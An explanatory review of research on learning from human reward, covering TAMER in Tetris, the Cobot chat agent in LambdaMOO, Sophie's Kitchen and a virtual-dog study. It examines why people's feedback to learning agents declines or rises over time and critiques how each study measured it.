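# Why people give learning robots and agents less feedback as training goes on, and what keeps them teaching

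## Teaching by reward, and how engagement is measured

A person can teach a robot or a software agent by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval, usually with two buttons, without programming it or demonstrating the task. The machine changes its behaviour in ways that increase approval. Researchers took the idea from animal training, in which a trainer shapes a trick by rewarding closer and closer attempts. They call it interactive shaping, learning from human reward, or learning from evaluative feedback. The person who gives the signals is the teacher, though many papers say "trainer", and the robot or agent is the learner.

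Teaching by reward requires little of the teacher. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter can often still see that one is flying badly. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone, then computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that feedback works when a person finds demonstration too hard, and also when the person knows that something went wrong but could not say what to do instead. They wanted a method that people with no technical training could use.

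Teaching by reward is vulnerable because it depends on a person to give the signals. A program's scoring rule gives rewards for as long as the program runs, but people tend to give less feedback over time, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) report in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. How much that matters depends on how the learner uses the signals and what it does when there are none.

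### Policy, reward and time step

Much of this research uses Tetris. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a board, the player fits them together, and a row disappears once it is full. The game ends when the stack of pieces grows past the top. A time step is one decision by the learner, which in these experiments means choosing where one falling piece will land. The state is the situation the learner faces at that step, made up of the current stack and the falling piece. A policy is the rule that turns any state into an action, so teaching a learner means changing its policy.

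Reward is a number that scores what just happened. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance (say, one point per cleared row in Tetris), and the learner looks for the policy with the largest return, the sum of all the reward still to come. The learner usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, of its full value.

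Assigning credit to individual moves is hard. If a game ends at the three-hundredth piece, any of the three hundred placements may have caused the loss, and the learner can only tell good placements from bad by playing many games.

### How TAMER learns from a teacher

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), is based on the idea that a human teacher has already done this sorting. A person who sees a piece land on top of a hole knows that it will block the row for a long time, and presses the disapproval key straight away. Because the person's judgment already includes the placement's later consequences, the learner can treat the key press as a label on that one action instead of adding it to a long sum.

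In each time step the program does the following:

1. It reads the signal *h* that the teacher has given since the previous step: positive for approval, negative for disapproval, zero for nothing.
2. If *h* is not zero, it compares *h* with the feedback that its model predicted for the last action. The difference is the error.
3. It adjusts the model to make that error smaller.
4. It computes the predicted feedback for every action open to it in the new state, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

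The model is a function H(s,a) that estimates the feedback the teacher would give for action *a* in state *s*. (The papers put a hat on the H to distinguish the estimate from the teacher's actual preferences.) In the Tetris experiments, the model is linear. The program describes each placement with a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results.

In an invented example, the model has a single feature, the number of new holes that a placement creates, and its weight starts at 0. The learner drops a piece that creates two holes, the model predicts 0, and the teacher presses disapproval, so *h* is −1 and the error is −1. The update adds step size × error × feature to the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The model then predicts −0.2 for a placement that adds one hole and 0 for one that adds none, so the learner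 prefers the one that adds no holes, although the teacher never commented on either. In this way, a few presses can change the learner's play on boards that the teacher has not seen.

The learner in step 4 takes the greedy action, the one it currently predicts to be best. It has no separate routine for trying new things, because Knox and Stone found that the teacher's disapproval supplies enough variety. Repeated disapproval lowers the predicted value of the current favourite below that of another action, and the learner switches. It therefore depends on the teacher, because an action that nobody criticises stays the favourite.

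In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) describe TAMER as the extreme case of a wider tendency to discount future human reward heavily. TAMER's discount factor is 0, so it values only the feedback on the immediate action. The other human-reward systems they reviewed used factors between 0.7 and 0.99, mostly well below what is normal for programmed rewards.

In faster tasks, the program must also account for people's delay in reacting. In Tetris, the pieces fell at less than one per second, so the program could assign each press to the last placement. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a press referred to a moment 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If a press arrives just as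 a new time step begins, the step that just ended gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER learns fast and levels off early. Nine people trained Tetris agents for the 2009 paper, and by the third game those agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows. A standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone ran themselves reached about 30 rows after hundreds of games. Programs that search over whole policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of rows per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so and did not improve in the first hundred or more. Later versions of TAMER replace the linear model with a deep neural network that takes screen pixels as input.

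### What the learner does when the teacher is silent

When *h* is zero, TAMER skips the second and third steps. Knox and Stone's reason was that a silent teacher may have stopped paying attention, or may have quit because the policy was good enough. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) kept this rule in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, a study that let people train a Tetris agent over the internet for up to a week. The agent stopped learning until the next signal. They contrast this with the version in Knox's 2012 doctoral dissertation, so programs called TAMER may not all handle silence in the same way.

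The obvious alternative is to code silence as a reward of zero and use an ordinary reinforcement learner. The problem, as Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing*, is that zero is better than the −1 the learner avoided and worse than the +1 it might have received.

Suppose a teacher has praised one kind of placement until its estimated value is 0.9, while a rival placement's is 0.5. The teacher is satisfied and stops giving feedback. One kind of learner treats silence as zero reward, looks only at immediate reward and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reward. Its estimate for the praised placement will fall from 0.9 to 0.72, then 0.58, then 0.46, so after three silent steps it switches to the rival placement. Under TAMER's rule the estimate stays at 0.9.

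A drop in feedback therefore harms different learners in different ways. A TAMER agent loses the chance to improve. In the 2009 Tetris experiment, most teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and from the sixth game on most of the agents played a fixed policy.

### The Tetris learner and its score

Tetris suits this research because almost everybody knows the game and nobody can write down a good policy from memory. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, the earlier conference paper on the week-long study, Li, Hung and colleagues report that the standard board, 20 rows by 10 columns, has more than 2 to the power of 200 possible states. No learner can store a value for each of them, so the agent learns from features of the board instead.

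The learner in the two main Tetris studies uses 46. Twenty-three of them describe the shape of the stack:

- the heights of the 10 columns;
- the 9 differences in height between neighbouring columns;
- the height of the tallest column;
- the number of holes;
- the total depth of the wells (narrow shafts in the surface) and the depth of the deepest one.

The other 23 features are the squares of these numbers, which let a linear model penalize a very tall stack more than in proportion to its height. For each possible placement, the program computes the features before the piece lands and again after it lands and any full rows are cleared. The difference is the input to H(s,a). The learner chooses only where the piece ends up, and separate code rotates and slides it there.

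Game scores during training are a poor measure of what the teacher has achieved, because the policy changes in the middle of a game and scores depend heavily on luck with the pieces. In the 2009 experiment, one game of 809 rows visibly raised the average of all nine teachers. Later studies therefore measure offline performance. The researchers save the learner's policy at regular points, switch learning off, let the saved policy play 20 games with nobody watching, and take the mean number of cleared rows. Knox, Glass and colleagues saved the policy every 80 time steps in *How humans teach agents*, a laboratory study with undergraduates, and Li and colleagues saved it every 200.

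### Duration, quantity and frequency

Li and colleagues define engagement as depth of participation and measure it by how long people train, how many feedback signals they give and how often they give them.

Duration can be measured in minutes or time steps. These can differ because teachers in the week-long study could set the speed at which the pieces fell, so someone who doubled the speed would teach for twice as many steps in the same time. Li and colleagues report both measures.

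Quantity is the total number of signals. A teacher who feels strongly can press the key several times for one placement, and in the laboratory study each press raised the strength of the signal, up to a limit of 4 in either direction. Four presses on one piece count as four signals but only one step with feedback. The number of steps with feedback is closer to the number of labels the learner receives. Li and colleagues again report both counts.

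Frequency is the share of time steps, or of the learner's actions, that receive feedback. Knox and colleagues compute it over blocks of 80 steps. Li and colleagues plot a slightly different measure, the number of presses per 200 steps, which can exceed 200 if a teacher presses repeatedly.

Quantity is the product of the number of steps taught, the share of steps that get feedback, and the number of presses per answered step. A teacher who stays for 1,000 steps, responds on 30% of them and presses twice each time gives 600 signals. So does a teacher who stays for 2,000 steps, responds on 15% and also presses twice each time. An interface that raises quantity may have done so only by keeping people teaching for longer. None of the three measures assesses whether the signals were good, which takes a test of offline performance or some other check on what the learner learned.

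### Leaving and slowing down

Researchers often plot feedback for a whole group over time. The curve may fall only because of dropout, where some teachers end the training altogether, even if the remaining teachers respond as often as before. Falling frequency means that a teacher who is still training the agent responds to fewer steps.

In an invented example, ten teachers each respond on 50 of the first 100 steps, with one press each time, so the group gives 500 signals. Five of them then leave. In the next 100 steps the group gives only 250 signals, even though the five who stayed respond as often as before. The table compares this with two other ways a curve can fall.

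| Invented group of ten | Signals in steps 1–100 | Signals in steps 101–200 | Signals per remaining teacher in steps 101–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leave, five keep responding on 50 steps | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| All ten stay and respond on 25 steps | 500 | 250 | 25 |
| Five who responded on 80 steps leave; five who respond on 20 stay | 500 | 100 | 20 |

The group count cannot distinguish the top two rows. Dividing it by the number of people still teaching does distinguish them, but this average is misleading in the bottom row. It drops from 50 to 20 because the people who gave the most feedback left, although every remaining teacher behaves as before. Only a comparison that follows the same people through the session is safe.

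Knox and colleagues came close to this by excluding anyone who stopped before a fixed number of steps, 720 in one experiment and 800 in the next. A falling curve in their data therefore reflects teachers slowing down, but the data omit those who quit early. In the week-long study, every teacher in the comparison group, which used the plain interface, had stopped by step 2,800, so anything plotted for that group after that point reflects the teachers' absence. When a learner's teacher had stopped, Li and colleagues carried the learner's final offline performance forward into the later averages.

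Boredom is the obvious explanation when people who are still teaching give less feedback. If it is the cause, feedback should fall with time whatever the learner does. If the cause is the learner's visible progress, feedback should fall as the play improves, because there is less to correct, and rise again when the learner starts to make mistakes. Task difficulty could raise or lower feedback, since a hard task gives the teacher more errors to respond to but also more reason to give up. The Tetris teachers of 2009 who stopped by the fifth game told the researchers that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. That sounds like a judgement about progress, though a bored person might well say the same.

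## Cobot, a chat agent whose users stopped rewarding it

Almost a decade before the TAMER Tetris experiment, a team at AT&T Labs let the users of an online chat community train a software agent named Cobot. Over five months, the users rewarded it less and less, which raised the same question as the Tetris experiment: whether people give less feedback because they are bored or because they are satisfied. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper on TAMER, describes Cobot as the first software agent to learn from both human reward and human punishment. The fullest account is *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006).

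LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its rooms are chat channels where users can talk or act by typing verbs. When a user types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that that user comforts Buster. Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. Something happened there every ten or eleven seconds.

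Cobot had been there since September 1999 and was already popular. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, answered questions about them, and chatted by pulling sentences out of documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto. With few exceptions, it only responded to what people did. On 10 May 2000 the team gave it nine actions that it could take unprompted:

- staying silent;
- four ways to start a topic (announcing that it wanted to discuss sports, announcing that it wanted to discuss politics, or uttering a sentence from either section of the *Boston Globe*);
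- two versions of the roll call, a local word game in which one user calls out a complaint or a slogan and everyone who agrees joins in;
- a comment on the state of the room, such as "It sure is quiet";
- an introduction between two users who had not yet interacted in front of it.

Cobot picked one of the nine every few minutes. The team had tuned this rate in a private room, because LambdaMOO users have little patience with programs that talk too much.

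Anybody could type a "reward" or "punish" verb at any time. Cobot credited the signal to its latest unprompted action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. It also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. This added noise, since users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them. Some users also rewarded Cobot's replies to them, and the program credited those rewards to its latest unprompted action instead.

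### A separate model for each user

Cobot learned a separate policy from each user's signals. Each policy used features such as how busy the room was, how many of that user's regular companions were there, and whether somebody had just made a roll call. Every feature had a weight for each of the nine actions. All the weights began at zero, so a new user's policy gave every action the same probability, about 11%.

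The team used separate models for three reasons. Users wanted different things, and the team expected a few people to do a disproportionate share of the training and did not want them to control what everybody else saw. Isbell and colleagues also thought that users would soon lose interest unless they could see their training take effect. The whole community could be expected to answer fewer than 700 of Cobot's actions a month, and a single model that also had to track which of some 250 people were present would have learned too slowly to show users that effect.

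When several users were in the room, Cobot acted on a mixture of their policies. The team cites Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* for the method. Shelton assumes that one person's rewards can't be compared with another's, so a user whose rewards are twice as large should not get twice the control. His algorithm gives everyone present the same total voting weight and puts more of each person's weight on the situations that matter most to them. It then looks for a set of votes in which no user could do better by changing only their own. When someone leaves, their vote disappears and the behaviour changes at once, with no relearning.

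The motivational argument for this design is plausible, but the team did not test it. Every user interacted with the same version of Cobot, so there was no comparison group with a shared, slower model.

### Five months of feedback

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of these actions, or about 5%. Isbell and colleagues call each of the 3,171 an event, so an action that drew several rewards or punishments counts as one event.

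Of the 254 users who gave Cobot feedback, 218 did so on 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 on 50 or more. Isbell and colleagues call the small group who spent substantial time training Cobot its "parents". One of them, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of all feedback events. User S, another of the most dedicated trainers, gave feedback on 69.

Cobot learned almost nothing for most users, and its policies for them stayed close to the starting policy, which made every action equally likely. The team suggests that these users gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that they may not have had one. Cobot did learn a clear preference for M and for S. The table gives its policies for these two users and the entropy of each, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and 2.2 if all nine actions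 are equally likely.

| User | Actions answered | Preferred behaviour | Its probability before training | Its probability in the learned policy | Entropy of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 594 | Roll calls (two actions) | 22% | 99% | 0.03 |
| S | 69 | Comments on the room (one action) | 11% | 38% | 1.93 |

The training also changed what Cobot did in public. When M was in the Living Room, Cobot's actions shifted strongly towards roll calls, and when M left they became more evenly spread again. The same happened with comments on the room when S came and went. A dedicated teacher could therefore see the effect of the training, as the designers had intended. Most other users could have seen little, because the policies Cobot had learned for them had hardly changed.

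### What the falling curve measured

Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds. Cobot's fell, but this can happen even when nobody gives fewer signals.

Net reward can fall even when users give just as much feedback, if some rewards turn into punishments. Suppose 100 actions bring ten rewards one month, and 100 actions bring six rewards and four punishments the next. Net reward falls from 10 to 2, although users gave ten signals both times. To check for this, Isbell and colleagues also plotted absolute reward, which adds up the size of every signal and ignores its sign. That curve fell as well, for all users together and for M and S separately, so the decline was not just a shift towards punishment.

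Absolute reward still differs from a count of signals. A hug counted for less than an explicit reward, and a user could reward the same action several times. The 594 actions that received feedback from M had a total absolute reward of 607.63, or about one point each, so the two measures are nearly equal for M. The 69 that received feedback from S had a total of 105.93, or about one and a half points each. S's curve could have fallen partly because S stopped repeating feedback on the same action.

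The plots also show a running average, which is the total reward so far divided by the number of actions so far. A running average can keep falling long after users' behaviour has settled. Suppose that users answer 10 in every 100 actions for the first 1,000 actions and 4 in every 100 from then on. The running average is 10% after 1,000 actions, 7% after 2,000 and 5.5% after 4,000, even though the rate of feedback hasn't changed since action 1,000. An early burst of curiosity followed by a steady, lower rate of feedback would therefore look much like a gradual loss of interest.

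The captions in both the 2006 article and the team's first report, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), also wrongly describe the horizontal axis as counting only the actions that received feedback. The axis runs to about 60,000, but only 3,171 actions received feedback, so it must count all of Cobot's unprompted actions. The curves therefore reflect how often people responded as well as how strongly. *Cobot*, a shorter conference paper by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues on the same data, labels the axis "Time".

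### Boredom or satisfaction

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations for the fall in feedback. The first is that users' tastes change as they get used to Cobot's behaviour or bored with it, so a feature they enjoy when it is new ends up irritating them. The second is that users whose tastes stay the same stop responding once Cobot does what they want, because they see no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake.

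The evidence for boredom is mostly the researchers' own experience. During their long time in LambdaMOO, they had watched objects go from novelty to nuisance, but they concede that the effect is hard to quantify. In their first report they planned to add new actions to keep Cobot "fresh and interesting", but the 2006 article reports no test of whether new actions restored the feedback.

The 2006 article reports how people responded to new features before Cobot could learn. When Cobot first offered its social statistics, interactions with it jumped from 3 to over 50 per 1,000 events in the room. Other new features brought further jumps. Each time the rate levelled off, but it stayed higher than before the feature arrived. These figures cover every kind of interaction with Cobot, so they provide little direct evidence about rewards.

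If users were bored, they mostly ignored Cobot rather than punishing it. One of the more active trainers, User O, seems to have especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated the same one, and Cobot's model learned this from O's signals. If most bored users had behaved like O, net reward would have dropped while absolute reward held up, but both dropped.

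The argument that users gave less feedback because they were satisfied rests on M and S. Both had strong preferences, Cobot learned them, and both gave feedback less often as the months went by. Isbell and colleagues call this "strong empirical evidence", which seems overstated. M could also have given less feedback because of being tired of roll calls. Satisfaction explains S's case less well, because the policy learned from S still chose something other than S's favourite action 62% of the time. Perhaps S liked the mixture, but if not, there was plenty left to correct.

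Isbell and colleagues do not report how many of the 63,123 actions took place while M or S was in the room. If M visited less often in September than in May, M's curve would fall even if M gave feedback on the same share of the actions they saw.

Whatever is true of M and S, satisfaction cannot explain why most of the 254 users stopped giving feedback, because Cobot had not learned what they liked. Isbell and colleagues describe them as having a "passing interest", and the simplest reading is that they tried the verbs a few times and moved on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) reports more generally that teachers tend to give less frequent feedback as learning progresses, for example because of boredom and fatigue. Cobot's logs are compatible with that but cannot establish the cause. Nobody tested whether M would start using the verbs again if Cobot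 stopped doing roll calls for M, as a satisfied teacher should.

### Judging success without average reward

Under both explanations, average reward is a poor measure of the agent's performance. If users' preferences change, a lower score may reflect only that change. If satisfied users stop giving feedback, the agent can lose reward by improving, and its score will be lowest with the people it serves best.

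Isbell and colleagues therefore used other checks. They ranked the nine actions by how well M had rewarded them, by their probability in the policy learned for M, and by how much more often Cobot took them when M was there. The rankings agreed almost perfectly for M and very strongly for S. This is good evidence that the learning algorithm worked, but weaker evidence that users liked the result, because it compares Cobot with the same signals that trained it. Unlike a Tetris agent, which has a game score that does not depend on its teacher, a chat agent meant to be interesting or amusing has no such independent measure. The team did not report asking M or S whether they were pleased.

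### A chat room is not a teaching session

These 254 people came to LambdaMOO to talk and had not been asked to teach Cobot, whose actions scrolled past among everything else. The rate of five answered actions in a hundred includes quiet hours and conversations in which nobody was paying attention to Cobot, so it is not comparable to the feedback frequency of someone who sits down to train an agent for half an hour.

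The feedback was also public. Users who had ignored Cobot began to play with it when they saw others doing so, and some competed to rank high on its list of favourite playmates. A hug or a spank in front of others may have been meant more as a joke than as a lesson. The room's population also kept changing, so the curve for all users combines the effects of people leaving, people visiting less often, and any drop in feedback from those who were present. Isbell and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in such a community.

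One user, P, came closer to an ordinary teacher by following Cobot to its home, a room where it was generally alone and acted more often than usual, and training it there. P seems to have had different preferences there than in the Living Room. The change in P's feedback over time would be the most useful curve in the data set for comparison with laboratory studies, but the team published only the difference in preferences.

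Since then, it has become common for agents to learn from people who were not assigned to teach them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes training chatbots on the heart reactions that ordinary users attach to replies. It calls these reactions "inherently sparse" but accepts them partly because there are enough of them at scale. Cobot learned each user's preferences from that user alone, so when one person stopped giving feedback, other users' feedback could not replace it.

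## Sophie's Kitchen and feedback over one short session

Thomaz and her supervisor, Cynthia Breazeal, ran a study in which people taught a simulated robot for half an hour in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. People gave more rewards per action as the session went on, according to *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), Thomaz's doctoral thesis at the MIT Media Lab. She had expected them to lose interest, as Cobot's users did when they rewarded it less over the months.

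### Baking a cake by reward

The robot, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and it can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One correct sequence that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions. After some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, the word "disaster" flashes on the screen, the kitchen resets, and Sophie starts a new trial.

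The teacher sends a reward by clicking and dragging the mouse. Dragging up makes a green box (approval) and dragging down makes a red one (disapproval). A longer drag sends a stronger signal, and the reward can be any number from −1 to 1. The game doesn't wait for a reward, but a short delay after each action leaves time for one.

TAMER treats the teacher's signal as a label on one action, but Sophie treats it as reward to add up over time. Sophie's algorithm is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that stores a number Q(s,a) for each action in each state. This number estimates the return from taking that action. After every action, the program updates it:

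Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × (highest Q in the new state) − Q(s,a)]

The reward just received is r, the step size is 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.75. Sophie chooses its next action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely.

If all the values start at 0 and the teacher sends +0.8 when Sophie picks up the flour, the value of picking up the flour in that state rises to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, ignoring the game's own small penalty. The teacher sees no change yet, because Sophie has moved on to another state. The reward only affects Sophie's choice when it returns to the first state, often after a disaster has reset the kitchen.

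The game also gives its own rewards: −1 for a disaster, a positive reward for a finished cake, and −0.04 for every other step, to encourage short sequences. Sophie therefore keeps learning when the teacher gives no feedback, whereas a TAMER agent stops.

### Eighteen teachers in a laboratory

Thomaz recruited 18 people from the MIT campus by email. They rated their machine learning experience at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each received $5, plus up to $10 depending on how quickly and accurately their Sophie learned the task. The training took about 30 minutes.

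The written instructions told participants they could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback. They could click on an object to make a reward refer to it. The learning algorithm treated these rewards like any others, but Thomaz wanted to see what people would try to communicate.

Participants decided when to end the session. They pressed a button when they believed that Sophie could bake the cake alone, or when they had "had enough fun with the training game". All but one successfully taught the task, according to the MIT Media Lab's short project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*.

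### A reward for three actions in four

Thomaz expected feedback to fall, citing the Cobot study. Over the whole session, the 18 teachers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action (standard deviation 0.18). The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz's bar charts, which plot each teacher's ratio by quarter, show more teachers near or above one reward per action by the third quarter.

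The same 18 people appear in all three charts, so teachers dropping out can't explain the rise. But Thomaz gives no average for each quarter and no significance test. She also leaves the last quarter out of these charts without saying why, although she uses data from it elsewhere in the chapter.

The ratio also differs slightly from feedback frequency. A teacher can reward the same action twice, so a bar can exceed 1. Some of the rise could therefore come from people sending more rewards for actions they were already responding to.

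### Why people might give more

Thomaz's explanation is that people worked out what their rewards did and adjusted their feedback. In interviews after the game, many participants said they gave more feedback once they concluded that it was helping Sophie learn. Many also described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This fairly describes a Q-learning agent, which acts almost at random at first and shows what it has learned only after a restart.

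The drop in object rewards supports this explanation. Many people tried them early in the session and later stopped, and many said in interviews that these rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right that clicking on an object made no difference. If the same people sent more of the signal that worked and dropped the one that did nothing, they were probably paying attention to the effects of their feedback. Boredom alone would have reduced both. But people may also have dropped the object rewards because sending them took more careful aim with the mouse.

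The interviews are weaker evidence because Thomaz does not say how many people gave this account, and they gave it after the session, when they already knew how the training had turned out. The questionnaire asked participants whether their interaction had improved Sophie's performance and whether Sophie seemed to need them less over time. Comparing those answers with each person's reward ratio would have been a better check, but Thomaz does not report that comparison.

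There are several other possible explanations:

- **The session was short and paid.** Half an hour may not be long enough for people to get bored, and a bonus of up to $10 gave them a reason to keep going. This could explain why feedback did not fall, but it doesn't explain why it rose. A short session does not guarantee steady feedback either, as the 2009 Tetris experiment showed.
- **People were getting used to the controls.** Participants had only a moment to practise with the mouse before the game started. As they became quicker, they could have responded to more actions without changing their minds about what the rewards did.
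- **Sophie needed help almost throughout.** The task is long, and a single bad move can end a trial. Once Sophie could bake the cake, the teacher pressed the button and the session ended. A satisfied teacher therefore left instead of staying and going quiet, so the design gave satisfaction little chance to reduce feedback. If it did so anywhere, it was probably in the last quarter, which Thomaz does not show.
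- **There was more to praise.** On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive, and most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. People who like to praise will find more to praise as the learner improves, whatever they believe about the effect of their rewards.

The last of these is the most serious alternative, because it also predicts that feedback will rise as the learner improves. Plotting positive and negative rewards separately for each quarter would help tell the two explanations apart. If people had come to see their feedback as useful, they should have given both kinds more often relative to the occasions for them, but if they just had more to praise, only positive rewards should have risen.

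The study is still a good counterexample to the idea that feedback always declines from the start of training. It doesn't show that feedback would stay high for hours or weeks, or after the learner had mastered the task.

### Guidance and undo

After the first study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learner: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that showed its internal state, and a better response to errors.

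The guidance channel came from an unexpected use of the rewards. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with these objects yet, so Thomaz concludes that people were telling Sophie what to pick up next. Thomaz and Breazeal found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) that people used rewards to steer future actions as well as to judge past ones. This complicates the ratio of 0.77, because some of those rewards were not feedback on an action.

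In the new version, the teacher could right-click on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action and, if guidance arrived, chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Sophie needed an average of 368 actions to learn the task from non-expert teachers who could give both guidance and feedback, compared with 816 from those who could only give feedback. If both groups had rewarded the same share of actions, the guidance group would have given less than half as many rewards and still taught the task, so less feedback can go with better teaching.

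For the third change, Thomaz made Sophie reverse its last action, where possible, after a reward below −0.25. If the teacher disapproved when Sophie picked up the spoon, Sophie put it down again. In an online experiment with 97 people, this reduced the average number of failed trials from 6.94 to 4.37. The "undo" response also showed the effect of disapproval immediately, so it could have tested her explanation for the rising feedback, that people give more when they can see what their signals do. If so, people teaching the "undo" version should have given more disapproval for each mistake. She reports how well the two versions learned, but not how much feedback each received.

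### Gaze as a signal of uncertainty

The remaining change was to make Sophie's uncertainty visible through where it looked, whereas Li and colleagues later displayed a Tetris agent's uncertainty on the screen. Before each action, the program found all the actions whose Q-values were close to the highest one, and Sophie turned to face the object involved in each for one second. Sophie looked at one object and acted if only one action stood out, but if four were nearly tied, it looked from object to object for up to four seconds, so the teacher could see that it was unsure from both the looking and the hesitation.

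Thomaz put the game online with a simpler recipe that needed no bowl or spoon, which shortened training to 5–15 minutes. Players entered a raffle instead of being paid, and the program assigned them to conditions at random. Both groups in this comparison could give rewards and guidance, but Sophie used the gaze behaviour with only one of them. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test imply 53 players in total.

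She measured the timing of guidance by counting how many nearly tied actions Sophie had, up to five, when each message arrived. She called three or more "high uncertainty" and three or fewer "low uncertainty". With gaze, 48% of guidance came at high uncertainty, compared with 36% without. The share at low uncertainty was 79% with gaze and 85% without.

These percentages add up to more than 100 because guidance given at exactly three options counts in both groups. The excess over 100% is the share given at exactly three, so subtraction gives categories that do not overlap:

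| Nearly tied actions when guidance arrived | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

People who saw Sophie's gaze therefore gave a moderately larger share of their guidance when she was less sure. Even so, about half of their guidance came when she had only one or two options. Both of Thomaz's differences are statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the increase at high uncertainty would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

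Thomaz concludes that people matched their guidance better to what the learner needed. But gaze also changed how long they had to respond. Without gaze, Sophie waited the same time before every action. With gaze, it waited longer when it had more options, so people had more time to send guidance at the moments when the share of guidance rose. A player who did not understand the gaze could have produced the same pattern. A third group, whose Sophie paused for just as long without looking at anything, would have separated the two explanations.

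Thomaz gives the shares but not the total number of guidance messages, so gaze may have raised the total, lowered it or left it unchanged. She doesn't report whether people gave more rewards either. The shares also depend on how often Sophie was uncertain, which could have differed between the groups.

She does not compare how well the two groups' agents learned. The abstract of her thesis claims that transparency improves teaching, "which in turn positively impacts the learning process", but the gaze experiment supports only the claim about teaching, and only for the timing of guidance. Better-timed guidance should help learning, since a hint is more useful when the learner has several options to choose from. But Sophie's uncertainty reflects only its own Q-values, so it can be confident and wrong, and a teacher who waits for it to hesitate will then give guidance too late.

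In a more direct test, participants taught a physical robot, Leonardo, the names of three buttons and then asked it to turn them all on. With nine of them, Leonardo used gaze, nods, shrugs and other body language to show what it was attending to and when it was confused. With another nine, it mostly kept still and looked straight ahead. To check what the robot had learned, the first group asked it to point to a button 1.4 times on average, and the second group asked 6.9 times. The first group needed fewer checks because they could see whether the robot had understood. They also finished faster, in 105 seconds compared with 176, although that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.082). The experiment changed all of the body language at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of gaze, and the teachers were giving labels and commands, not rewards.

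## Virtual dogs and feedback that depends on the learner's progress

Cobot's satisfied users may have stopped giving feedback because of how well Cobot was doing, not because time had passed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) proposed a testable version of this idea. They suggested that people judge an action against what the learner usually does, so the same action can bring praise for a poor learner and criticism for a good one. They call this policy-dependent feedback. TAMER instead assumes that a given placement deserves the same signal however well the agent has been playing.

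### The same step after good and bad behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them examples. A bad dog walks straight through the green cells, an alright dog takes a long detour around them, and a good dog takes the shortest path that avoids them.

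After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Positive values stood for praise and treats, negative values for scolding and a mild electric shock, and the midpoint for doing nothing. The dog made three trips but learned nothing, because the researchers had programmed every move. The first two trips differed between groups, but every dog took the detour on the third, so the researchers compared how people rated the first step of that trip.

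| Dog's first two trips | Dog's third trip | Mean rating of the third trip's first step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Ratings after bad behaviour differed from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. The mean rating after bad behaviour is well below the median, so some people must have punished the improved dog too.

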